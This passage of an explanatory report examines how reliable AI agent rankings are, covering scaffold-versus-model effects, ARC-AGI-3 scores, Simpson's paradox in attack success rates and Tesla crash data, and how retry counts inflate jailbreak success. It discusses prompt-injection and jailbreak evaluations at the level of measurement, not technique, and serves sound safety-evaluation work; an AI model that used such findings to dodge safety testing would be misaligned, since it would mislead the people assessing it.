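Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two scaffolds would agree if they ranked the same models on the same tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement ran from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web (95% interval 0.004 to 0.577) to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard (0.631 to 0.947). These estimates are rough because six of the nine benchmarks had only two scaffolds and the others had three. The two intervals don't overlap, so the benchmarks seem to differ, but by an uncertain amount.

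A reliability coefficient also depends on which models are being compared. If they are all about equally good, V(model) is small and the coefficient falls, even if the benchmark is well designed. CORE-Bench Hard has the highest model reliability in HAL, but newer models have nearly reached its ceiling. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested some of them on a corrected version with 39 tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex CLI and 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 92.3% in Anthropic's Claude Code and 100% in CORE-Agent. The two models are one task apart in their makers' scaffolds and 19 tasks apart in CORE-Agent. The paper concludes that the effects of model and scaffold are "not cleanly separable".

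Pooling different benchmarks makes the order of models more reliable than lengthening one benchmark does. For the same total number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project that reliability rises from about 0.44 with one benchmark to 0.75 with nine. In their pooled estimates, which measure success in log-odds, V(model) is about 0.61 and V(model × scaffold) about 0.13. Another 0.27 comes from models suiting particular benchmarks, and 0.30 from models suiting a particular scaffold on a particular benchmark. With one scaffold and unlimited tasks, a single benchmark has a reliability of 0.61/(0.61 + 0.27 + 0.13 + 0.30), or 0.47. Using nine benchmarks divides the 0.27 and the 0.30 by nine, which raises reliability to 0.76. This gain is only useful to someone who wants to know how models do at agent work in general. An airline choosing a customer-service model would learn little from adding programming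 contests.

The pooled estimates matched the order of models on four other benchmarks better than HAL's plain averages did, with a mean rank correlation of 0.79 versus 0.46. But each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models, and chance could explain any one of the four differences.

### From capability to safety

The HAL benchmarks measure whether agents complete their tasks, so their coefficients don't apply directly to safety rankings. The same formula can be used for safety rankings, with variances taken from safety tests. For the four models that HarnessRisk ran in three scaffolds, it gives a reliability of roughly 0.7 for one scaffold and 0.9 for the average of three. Much of the ranking comes from the models themselves because their average attack success rates differ widely, from 24% to 67%. These reliability figures are only rough estimates because they are based on four models.

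In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, the coefficient was only 0.251, mainly because models changed rank between benchmarks. Gringras attributes about 59% of the random variance to these changes and projects that using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient only to 0.51. Testers therefore cannot assume that scaffolds are always the best use of a testing budget.

Safety decisions often depend on a threshold as well as a ranking. A company might require that attacks succeed in no more than 1% of attempts. A scaffold that raises every model's attack success rate equally doesn't change the ranking, but it can push all the models over the limit. Hardy and colleagues calculate a separate coefficient that counts such shared shifts as error. It was lower than the ranking coefficient on all nine benchmarks and close to zero on several, so a leaderboard can rank models fairly consistently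 and still be a poor basis for judging whether they meet a threshold.

### Does the scaffold matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the scaffold often affects a leaderboard's order, at least on long tasks and among leading models of similar ability, because it controls what information a model receives and what happens after an error. To test this, they ran three models in each of three scaffolds they had built, using 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The minimal scaffold keeps the whole history and never retries a failed tool. The improved one summarises the history and retries, and the full one also checks the agent's work and can return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

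| Tasks solved | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

For a given model, the variance between scaffolds averages 18.48 squared percentage points, which is 7.8 times the average variance between models for a given scaffold (2.37). Zhang and colleagues caution that this ratio is not universal.

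It also exaggerates the scaffold's effect on the order. The three models' average score rises from 53.2% in the minimal scaffold to 63.2% in the full one, and that shared improvement accounts for 16.67 of the 18.48. The remaining 1.81 is interaction. That 1.81 is also part of the 2.37 between models, which leaves 0.56 for differences between the models' averages. The interaction is therefore about three times as large as those differences, and the grid provides no real evidence that any of the three models is best.

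Zhang and colleagues count six reversals in nine comparisons, each of two models in two scaffolds. Reversals were likely from the start, because they had picked models within one point of each other on a coding leaderboard. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead, which is one success in 200 attempts.

They also cite HAL results that show how large a shared shift can be. On a small set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in the SWE-Agent scaffold and 34% in HAL's general-purpose one. GPT-5, at medium reasoning, solved 46% and 12%. Both models scored 34 points lower in the general-purpose scaffold, so Claude led by 22 points in each. A third model, o4-mini, differed by nearly 48 points between the scaffolds, so the shift was not the same for every model.

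In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found much smaller effects on the share of tasks solved. They ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks.

| Tasks solved | Goose | OpenCode | OpenHands-SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 48% | 50% | 50% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 38% | 46% | 46% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by 0 to 8 points, while changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. Qwen led in all three scaffolds, and it still does under a separate count of solved tasks in the paper, which implies rates up to 4 points lower. The scaffold affected cost far more than pass rate. Per solved task, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens (the units of text providers charge for) as Goose.

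Several differences between the experiments could reconcile their results. Zhang and colleagues deliberately built scaffolds that ranged from almost no support to a great deal. Vats and Golev compared three finished products and gave them largely identical instructions, which removed one of the main ways scaffolds differ. Variance depends on which scaffolds and models an experiment includes, so choosing very different scaffolds and near-equal models will produce a high ratio almost automatically.

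The smaller experiment is also imprecise. Its largest scaffold gap is 8 points, with a 95% interval from 0 to 18, so it cannot rule out effects as big as those in the larger experiment.

An agent's pass rate can also stay about the same across scaffolds while the tasks it solves change. OpenHands-SDK solved 69% of the tasks that involved writing a program from scratch, against 38% for each of the other two scaffolds, but did worse on other tasks. Nadgir and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, although the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. In a safety test, two scaffolds could likewise let through the same number of attacks but be vulnerable to different ones.

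Larger collections of results have not settled whether the model or the scaffold matters more. In the pooled HAL data, scaffolds vary about as much as models (standard deviations of 0.79 and 0.78 in log-odds). The interval for scaffolds is wide, from 0.06 to 1.74, mainly because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) puts the scaffold's apparent share of the variance at 38% in the public results for SWE-bench Verified. But in most of those runs, neither the model nor the scaffold appears in any other run, so no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

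The dispute matters when each team submits its own scaffold, because the shared effect can then change the ranking. That effect cancels out if every model runs in the same scaffolds. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, GLM-5.1 in the full scaffold beats GPT-5.4 in the minimal one by 10.5 points, though GPT-5.4 has the higher average.

### Two scaffolds on ARC-AGI-3

In November 2026, the order of two leading models on ARC-AGI-3 depended on which scores were compared. The test measures reasoning with puzzle games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in a scaffold adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% in the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% for Anthropic's Claude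 Fable 5.2 in the standard scaffold. Astra is therefore 21 points ahead of Fable when readers compare the best published scores, but almost 9 points behind when both use the standard scaffold. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) also reported the 100% and warned that it required a special test setup.

The gap probably has a lot to do with memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard scaffold lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had described a different setup, which retained the model's earlier reasoning and turned on compaction, which condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With those two changes, an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high. It completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official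 leaderboard had got past the first.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September, had already shown a similar split, scoring 62.7% in the standard scaffold and 99.9% in OpenAI's. Both scores depend on the model as well as the scaffold, so Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the scaffold alone in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 7.6 points more than GPT-6 Astra in the same standard scaffold.

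Both comparisons between Astra and Fable are valid, but they measure different things. The standard scaffold shows which model does better with ARC Prize's way of keeping notes. A developer who plans to use OpenAI's settings has good reason to care about Astra's 100%. To test whether Astra would still lead if each model had a scaffold suited to it, someone would need to compare that 100% with Fable's score in a scaffold adapted for Fable.

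### One scaffold for everyone, or a grid

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models fairly. The tester can run every model in one fixed scaffold, or run every model in several scaffolds and report how the scores vary. The second method needs at least two models and two scaffolds to be useful.

Using one fixed scaffold is cheaper and removes the shared effect. Any remaining lead must then come from the model or from how well it suits that scaffold, but the results can't separate the two. CORE-Agent, for example, would have been a poor choice for comparing GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 if the aim was to predict how they do in their makers' products. A grid reveals such cases, but its cost grows with every scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' full grid cost $216 and took 84 hours of total running time, while running three models in any one of its scaffolds cost between $67 and $78.

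The added cost of using several scaffolds matters more on expensive tests. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra in the standard scaffold. If every run cost that much, testing ten models would cost $260,000 in one scaffold and just over $1 million in four.

Testers can save money by using fewer tasks. The full set of HAL runs cost more than $47,000. Hardy and colleagues found that 15 tasks per benchmark reproduce the full ranking with an average rank correlation of 0.93, at 82% lower cost. Five scaffolds with 15 tasks per benchmark would therefore cost slightly less than one scaffold with all the tasks. Based on the pooled HAL estimates, using five scaffolds this way would raise the reliability of the model order from about 0.76 to 0.89. The gain could be much smaller, because the estimate of the model-scaffold interaction is very uncertain. The cost comparison also leaves out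 the work of getting each scaffold to run.

*Model or Scaffold?* recommends a compromise between the two designs, in which the leaderboard runs every new model in one simple reference scaffold, such as mini-swe-agent, and a few strong models in every new scaffold. With 20 models and 5 scaffolds, a full grid needs 100 runs and a fixed scaffold needs 20. Running three of the models in the other four scaffolds brings the total to 32, which is enough to check whether those three keep their order across scaffolds. The paper also advises checking each run's task results against its reported score before any analysis. In the public files, some runs had a total of zero, and including them made the estimated interaction between model and scaffold more than five times as large.

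## How can a system be safer in every category and still rank lower overall?

If a leaderboard runs a few models in five scaffolds and the rest in only one, each model's average depends partly on which scaffolds it ran in. The same problem arises whenever the totals for two systems come from different mixes of easy and hard cases. In the extreme case, one system is safer than another in every category and still has the worse total. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects about half a century earlier.

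### A weighted average with unequal weights

Suppose an analyst sorts test cases into categories, such as scaffolds or types of attack. Let *r*(A, *k*) be system A's failure rate in category *k*, and let *w*(A, *k*) be the share of A's cases that fall in that category. The shares add up to 1, and together they are A's case mix. A's overall failure rate is a weighted average:

*R*(A) = *w*(A, 1) × *r*(A, 1) + *w*(A, 2) × *r*(A, 2) + …

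Simpson's paradox occurs when

*r*(A, *k*) < *r*(B, *k*) in every category *k*, but *R*(A) ≥ *R*(B).

A system's overall failure rate is an average of its failure rates in each category, weighted by the share of its test cases in that category. These shares can differ between systems. If most of system A's cases come from a category where every system fails often, A can have a higher overall failure rate than system B even though A fails less often in every category.

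The definition includes ties in the total, following Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). They point out that older definitions disagree about such cases. Simpson's own example was a tie. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* (2021) retells it, a treatment raised the recovery rate from 57% to 61% among men and from 40% to 44% among women, but half of the patients recovered overall, whether or not they were treated. Women recovered less often than men, and they made up 27 of the 40 treated patients but only 5 of the 12 untreated ones. Early Covid-19 data showed a full reversal. The share of known cases that ended in death was higher in Italy than in China overall but lower within every age group. That can only happen if the mix of ages among patients differed between the two countries.

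### A reversal built from measured attack rates

*HarnessRisk*, the test of agents against planted instructions, provides real rates for an AI example. MiniMax M3 had a lower attack success rate than GLM-5.2 in both the OpenClaw and Hermes scaffolds. Bai and colleagues tested every pairing of model and scaffold on the same 128 cases, so their results contain no paradox. One would appear if 90% of MiniMax M3's use were in OpenClaw and 90% of GLM-5.2's use were in Hermes. These shares are invented, and the example treats the measured rates as exact.

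| Attack success rate | OpenClaw | Hermes | Overall, invented usage | Overall, equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 14.8% | 29.6% | 23.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 23.8% | 26.9% | 39.3% |

MiniMax M3's overall rate is 0.9 × 31.2 + 0.1 × 14.8, or 29.6%. GLM-5.2's is 0.1 × 54.7 + 0.9 × 23.8, or 26.9%. Someone who saw only these totals would conclude that GLM-5.2 is slightly safer, although MiniMax M3 is safer in both scaffolds. The last column uses the same half-and-half mix for both models, which restores MiniMax M3's lead. Recomputing overall rates with one mix for every system is called standardisation.

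The analyst can also split the gap between the totals into two parts. GLM-5.2's total minus MiniMax M3's is −2.7 points. The rate effect shows how much of this comes from the models' different rates, using the average of their two mixes, which here is half and half:

0.5 × (54.7 − 31.2) + 0.5 × (23.8 − 14.8) = +16.25 points

The mix effect shows how much comes from the different usage shares, using the average of the two models' rates in each scaffold (42.95% in OpenClaw and 19.3% in Hermes):

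(0.1 − 0.9) × 42.95 + (0.9 − 0.1) × 19.3 = −18.9 points

GLM-5.2's higher rates raise its total by 16.25 points relative to MiniMax M3's, and its easier mix of surroundings lowers it by 18.9. These figures follow the convention of averaging the two systems' mixes. The rate effect would be 22.05 points with MiniMax M3's mix and 10.45 with GLM-5.2's, so it is positive either way.

This reversal requires quite lopsided usage. GLM-5.2 must have less than 24% of its use in OpenClaw even if MiniMax M3 runs only there, and MiniMax M3 must have more than 55% of its use in OpenClaw even if GLM-5.2 is never used there. The example also covers only two scaffolds. GLM-5.2 is safer in Nanobot, the third that Bai and colleagues tested, so MiniMax M3 isn't safer in every category once Nanobot is included.

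The ranking of some pairs of models cannot reverse, however their users are distributed. A weighted average always lies between the lowest and highest rates that go into it. MiniMax M3's worst rate in any of the three scaffolds is 31.2%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's best is 37.3% and Kimi K2.6's best is 55.2%, so no mix of the scaffolds can put MiniMax M3 behind either of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general rule that a reversal is impossible if the two systems' ranges of rates do not overlap. If they do, some pair of case mixes will produce one.

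The encyclopedia also cites simulations in which random data produced a reversal no more than about 3% of the time. That is only mildly reassuring, because AI systems don't meet a random mix of cases. Customers, testers and developers often choose a system because of the work they have for it.

### Why a shared set of cases rules the paradox out

If two systems face the same cases with the same weights, *w*(*k*) is the same for both, and the difference between their totals is

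*R*(B) − *R*(A) = *w*(1) × [*r*(B, 1) − *r*(A, 1)] + *w*(2) × [*r*(B, 2) − *r*(A, 2)] + …

When A is safer in every category, every bracket is positive, so the sum is too. The two systems need the same share of cases in each category, but not the same number of cases. For example, a system with 100 cases in each of two categories has the same mix as a system with 500 in each. An ordinary benchmark that gives every model the same questions and scores every answer is therefore immune to Simpson's paradox, even if its questions are badly chosen.

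The order of models on such a benchmark can still change from one category to another, but that is an interaction, not Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against confusing the two, because Simpson's paradox requires the comparison to go the same way in every category and the opposite way in the total. In an example of an interaction, MiniMax M3 is safer in OpenClaw and GLM-5.2 is safer in Nanobot. Their overall order depends on how much each scaffold counts in both models' averages. MiniMax M3 is safer overall if OpenClaw counts for more than about 38% of the total, and GLM-5.2 is safer if it counts for less. Either order reflects real differences between the models rather than a statistical illusion.

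Systems often rank much the same across different groups of users. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional companionship, tested 28 systems in conversations with the same 500 simulated people. When these people were grouped by situation or psychological traits, some groups were harder for the systems than others, but the ranking hardly changed. Where a group's ranking differed more from the overall one, the paper attributes the difference to small samples, some with as few as 19 people.

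No full Simpson's reversal in a ranking of AI models by safety seems to have been published. The closest candidate is *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026), in which Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das say their findings align with the paradox. They trained three small language models to avoid gender bias, then tested them for other biases with BBQ, a benchmark in which half of the questions give too little information to answer. After the training, accuracy on questions about physical appearance rose overall in all three models but fell significantly on the unanswerable half.

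That is a useful warning about averages, but it isn't Simpson's paradox. Accuracy rose on the answerable half but fell on the unanswerable half, and each model faced the same questions before and after training. For Llama 3.1 8B, Paraschou and colleagues report an average gain across all attributes of 3.68% on the unanswerable questions and 11.43% on the answerable ones. The combined gain was 7.56%, halfway between the two, as expected when both halves have equal weight.

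### Where case mixes differ

Systems can end up with different case mixes even when a tester meant to treat them equally, most simply because some results are missing. Bai and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 only in OpenClaw, where attacks succeeded in 47.7% of runs, compared with 54.7% for GLM-5.2. But they also ran GLM-5.2 in Hermes and Nanobot, where attacks succeeded much less often, and its average over the three scaffolds is 30.4%. Averaging the available scores would put GLM-5.2 more than 17 points ahead of Claude, even though Claude did better in the only scaffold they share. Claude's 7-point lead there is only about one standard error, so chance could explain it, but there is no evidence for a 17-point deficit. This isn't quite a case of Simpson's paradox, because nobody knows how Claude would have done in the other two scaffolds.

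A complete set of tests can become incomplete during scoring, for example when a tester drops the answers that a judge model refuses to grade. Leaving out broken runs, timeouts and answers in the wrong format also gives a system an easier set of cases if these failures are more common in hard cases. Averages over different kinds of attack need similar care, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) advises testers to state which cases an average includes.

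On some platforms, users rather than testers write the prompts. People with risky requests may prefer a model known for answering them, so that model gets a harder mix of prompts. Professional red-teamers, who try to make a system misbehave, can create a similar difference by adapting to what they find. Suppose simple attacks succeed 5% of the time against a strong system and 10% against a weak one, while elaborate attacks succeed 30% and 40% of the time. The team soon finds that simple attacks rarely work on the strong system, so it uses elaborate attacks in 80% of its attempts there, compared with 20% against the weak system. The overall success rates are then 25% for the strong system and 16% for the weak one. The strong system ranks lower because it faced more elaborate attacks, even though the testers did their job well.

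Failure rates from live use are the most prone to this reversal, because nobody assigns requests to systems at random. A company might send routine requests to a cheap model and difficult ones to its best model, and the best model could then have the higher overall failure rate. Incident counts are even harder to compare if nobody knows how much each system was used.

### Tesla's crash rates

Driver assistance provides a real example. From 2018, Tesla published quarterly reports on how far its cars travelled between crashes with and without Autopilot, a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) compares miles driven with Autopilot to miles that people drove themselves with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. Over the 11 quarters from mid-2018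 to early 2021, the crash rate with Autopilot was 43% lower on average.

But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are less frequent. In a study of a small group of cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of 55 miles per hour or more, compared with 30% of the miles without it. A large US study of ordinary drivers had found 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Goodall assumed that this ratio also held for Teslas and recalculated both crash rates for a mix of 28% freeway and 72% other roads, as in the US study. This reduced Autopilot's average advantage from 43% to 10%.

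| Crashes per 100 million miles | Autopilot, as published | Manual, as published | Autopilot, adjusted | Manual, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2019 | 30.6 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 46.3 |
| Q4 2019 | 32.6 | 47.6 | 52.6 | 48.3 |
| Q1 2020 | 21.4 | 50.3 | 34.5 | 51.0 |
| Q1 2021 | 23.9 | 48.8 | 38.6 | 49.5 |

The adjustment reversed the order in the first two of the 11 quarters in the table. In one of them, the last quarter of 2019, the assumed ratio implies about 30 crashes per 100 million freeway miles with Autopilot and 28 without it, and about 61 and 56 on other roads. Autopilot then looks worse on both kinds of road but 32% better overall, which is Simpson's paradox. However, nobody observed those separate rates. They follow from the assumption that other roads are 2.01 times as dangerous in both modes, so the same mode has to look better on both kinds of road. Tesla also did not publish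 the number of crashes, so chance could explain the reversals.

Goodall also adjusted for age. Young drivers crash more often, and those aged 16 to 24 are 12% of licensed US drivers but made up less than 1% of Tesla owners in a survey. Recalculating for the national mix of ages raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11%. This matters for comparing Teslas with other cars, but it can't change the order of the two modes, because the survey gives a single age profile for all Tesla owners. Goodall did not compare Teslas with the general public, since Tesla's definition of a crash was too unclear to match with national data.

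The case for adjusting the crash rates is much stronger than the case for any particular adjusted number, and the 10% figure is uncertain. The data on road use came from 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot, driven largely around Boston. Some roads with a 55-mile-per-hour limit are not freeways. Drivers also tend to switch Autopilot off before changing lanes or leaving a freeway, which leaves the riskier moments to manual driving, although Tesla counted crashes within five seconds of switching off as Autopilot crashes. Tesla later revised its past crash figures, as Goodall recorded in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023), so the exact percentages apply only to the original series.

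Tesla has since published crash rates by type of road in its *Article 39* dashboard, part of its application for approval in Europe. The dashboard covers Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a newer system that also requires an attentive driver. The rates below are for major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. A collision is major if an airbag or similar restraint deployed. The totals are calculated from the published counts.

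| Major collisions per million miles (share of miles) | Highway | Arterial | Urban collector | Local access | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, with active safety features | 0.213 (46%) | 0.459 (10%) | 0.760 (33%) | 0.999 (11%) | 0.507 |
| Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | 0.118 (63%) | 0.144 (11%) | 0.383 (22%) | 0.597 (4%) | 0.200 |

Full Self-Driving has the lower rate on every type of road and in the total, so there is no reversal, but the different mix of roads exaggerates its lead. Its overall rate is 61% lower than manual driving's, but would be 48% lower with manual driving's mix of roads. By the same decomposition as before, about 71% of the gap between the totals comes from lower rates on each type of road and 29% from the different mix of roads.

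Adjusting for road type doesn't make this a fair experiment. Tesla acknowledges that the figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones, all of which may affect when drivers turn the system on. It describes the results as associations, not estimates of cause and effect. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025) at Waymo, the driverless taxi company, calculated separate crash rates for human drivers on freeways and on surface streets, so that others can compare automated cars with people on the same type of road.

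### When the overall rate is the right one

Standardisation can also give the wrong answer. The computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that analysts cannot tell from the data alone whether to adjust, because the choice depends on why the case mixes differ. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, starts from the intuition that no drug can harm both men and women yet benefit people as a whole. He proves that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every group also makes it more likely overall, provided the action doesn't change the sizes of the groups. A drug does not change anyone's sex, so the separate results for men and women are the ones to trust. But a drug may change a patient's blood pressure, and comparing only patients who ended up with the same blood pressure removes part of the drug's effect.

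An AI agent can likewise change the mix of situations it meets. Suppose a cautious agent opens unknown attachments in 10% of its tasks and a bold one opens them in 60%. (These figures are invented.)

| Share of tasks that end in harm | Attachment opened | Attachment not opened | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious agent | 40% | 2% | 5.8% |
| Bold agent | 30% | 1% | 18.4% |

The bold agent does better in both columns, and with an equal mix it would also have the lower total, at 15.5% against 21%. But someone who replaced the cautious agent with the bold one would suffer about three times as much harm. The cautious agent stays safe partly by opening fewer attachments, and standardising the mix would ignore this. If users had decided which attachments to open, the same table would instead mean that the bold agent was safer at any given task and had a higher total only because its work was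 more dangerous.

Asking whether the system caused the mix is a good but incomplete first test, because Pearl shows that adjusting can introduce an error even when the system has no effect on the category. Suppose a platform flags some conversations as risky before the model replies. It flags all conversations from certain industries but, in other industries, only those of users who look skilled at attacks. Suppose also that a customer's industry affects which model it buys but not how skilled its users are. Among flagged conversations, users from the other industries will then be unusually skilled, and the models popular in those industries will look worse than they are. In other cases, neither the overall rate nor the adjusted one is right, because something else affects both the choice of system and the outcome. Weather and traffic could distort Tesla's figures in this way.

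For Autopilot, the right calculation depends on the decision. A driver already on a freeway who is deciding whether to turn it on needs to compare crash rates with and without Autopilot on freeways. An insurer predicting the number of crashes during Autopilot miles needs the overall rate, as long as people keep using Autopilot on the same mix of roads. If Autopilot led people to choose freeways over smaller roads, some of the change in that mix would also be an effect of the system.

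Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay argue, against Pearl, that either the separate or the combined figures can be correct for the same data in the same context, depending on the question or on outside information. They also dispute his claim that only causal reasoning can explain the paradox, because the conditions that produce it are purely arithmetical. The first objection conflicts with Pearl's account less than it seems to, because his rules concern what would happen if someone changed the system, and a ranking may be meant to answer a different question. The second is correct about the arithmetic, but a buyer can't use arithmetic alone to decide which column of the attachment table to believe.

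Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that Simpson's paradox can appear, disappear and reappear without end as data accumulate. A continuously updated ranking based on live use could therefore change order repeatedly as customers move between products, even if no system's behaviour in any category changed.

### Whose mix should everyone get?

Standardisation requires someone to choose a reference mix. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on training models to reflect people's differing preferences, illustrates two common choices. It measures how strongly a small language model favours the answers that people preferred, with those people grouped by education. It averages the results in two ways, weighting either every comparison equally, so that the groups with the most data dominate, or every education group equally. The model tended to match the preferences of the smaller groups less well, and the average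 across comparisons partly hid this. That average reflects the data researchers happened to collect, while weighting the groups equally requires a judgement about whose preferences should count.

If one system is safer in every category, it will rank first under any mix of categories applied to both systems, and the choice of mix affects only the size of its lead. MiniMax M3's lead over GLM-5.2 ranges from 9 points if all use is in Hermes to 23.5 if all use is in OpenClaw. The choice hardly matters for Tesla's newer system, whose collision rate is 48% lower with manual driving's mix of roads and 49% lower with its own. The mix would not have changed Goodall's percentages at all, but only because he assumed that other roads were 2.01 times as dangerous in both modes.

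When systems have different strengths, the reference mix can determine their ranking. With equal weight on all three scaffolds, MiniMax M3 averages 24.3% and GLM-5.2 averages 30.4%, but a company that runs all its agents in Nanobot should still choose GLM-5.2. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they assume that each scaffold matters equally, and few customers use all three. If a publisher reports each system's rate and number of cases in every category, such a company can apply its own mix.

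## When can two attack success rates be compared?

Giving every system the same mix of cases prevents Simpson's paradox, but two attack success rates can still measure different things. One tester may try each harmful request once, while another tries it 50 times and counts the attack as successful if any attempt works. Their judges may also make different mistakes. Attack results now count toward general safety scores too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models still refuse under common attacks.

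### What the rate is supposed to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues use a clinical trial to explain the problem. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. The claim that the new treatment is better also concerns future patients, so the researchers are using the trial figures to estimate survival in a wider population. If the 65% were survival after two years and the 40% survival after three, the figures would not support the claim, however large the trial was.

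Three things define the estimand, which is the quantity an attack success rate is meant to estimate. The success criteria determine which answers count as successful attacks. The distribution of goals determines how common each kind of harmful request is. The conditions cover the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. A tester also needs a rule for combining several attempts at the same request into one verdict.

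Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim at issue. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its estimand.

Using the same procedure for both systems does not guarantee a valid comparison. If one developer has trained its model on the test questions, the test no longer measures that model fairly. Sometimes a valid comparison requires different procedures. For example, comparing toxic speech in English and French requires one definition of toxic speech but different test material in each language.

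The choice of requests can also make a rate invalid. An earlier study of 17 attack methods used 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy and found one clear violation, seven borderline cases and two requests that the policy plainly allowed. A high success rate on such requests is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

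The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed shared criteria for grading jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it should refuse (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The grades depend on how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. A common scale could help testers agree on how serious a success must be before it counts, but they would still have to agree on how many attempts to allow.

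### How retries change the score

If a system fails on a share *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *K* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

A system that fails on 2% of single attempts scores 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) if an attack counts as successful when at least one of 50 attempts works. A system that fails on 10% of single attempts scores 10% if the tester tries only once. Comparing 64% with 10% would make the second system look much safer, although it is five times as likely to fail on any one attempt. With 50 attempts, it would score 99.5%.

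Some published comparisons have used different counting rules for the methods they compare. In one that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, a new attack method scored 89% against a Llama 2 model and an established method scored 31%. The new method had 392 responses per request to pick a success from, while the established method had only one.

To see how much retries matter, Chouldechova and colleagues gave 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models under 49 generation settings and collected 49 answers to each request under each setting. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed at around 20% under nearly all the settings. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 was much higher, and it rose under settings that made the answers more varied. In a second experiment, they simply repeated each of the 160 requests from the earlier study 50 times, and 83% of the requests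 produced at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. The best of the 17 attack methods had scored 88% on the same model. The two scores came from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little, but much of that method's success may have come from retries.

### Why equal numbers of attempts are not always enough

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success on every attempt. Real requests differ, and a system may refuse some of them every time and often give in to others. Attackers also learn from refusals, so a later attempt may have a better chance than the first. Because requests differ, two systems can change places even when the tester makes the same number of attempts on both, as in this invented example:

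| Share of requests counted as broken | System A: 2% chance on every request | System B: always fails on 10% of requests, never on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2% | 10% |
| Any of 50 attempts | 64% | 10% |
| All of 50 attempts | about 0% | 10% |

System A is safer if people ask once, and system B is safer if they keep trying. The last row uses the rule from *The Great Pretender* (2026), which counts a request as broken only if every attempt succeeds. This rate measures how reliably an attack works, so it falls as the number of attempts grows.

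If single attempts succeed 10% of the time on average, the success rate after 50 attempts can be anywhere from 10% to 99.5%, depending on how the risk is spread over the requests. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. In their model, the share of requests that have not succeeded after *N* attempts falls roughly in proportion to *N* to the power −α. A small α means many requests have almost no chance of success, so the attack success rate climbs slowly. With α = 0.2 and an average single-attempt rate of 10%, about 51% of requests would succeed within 50 attempts.

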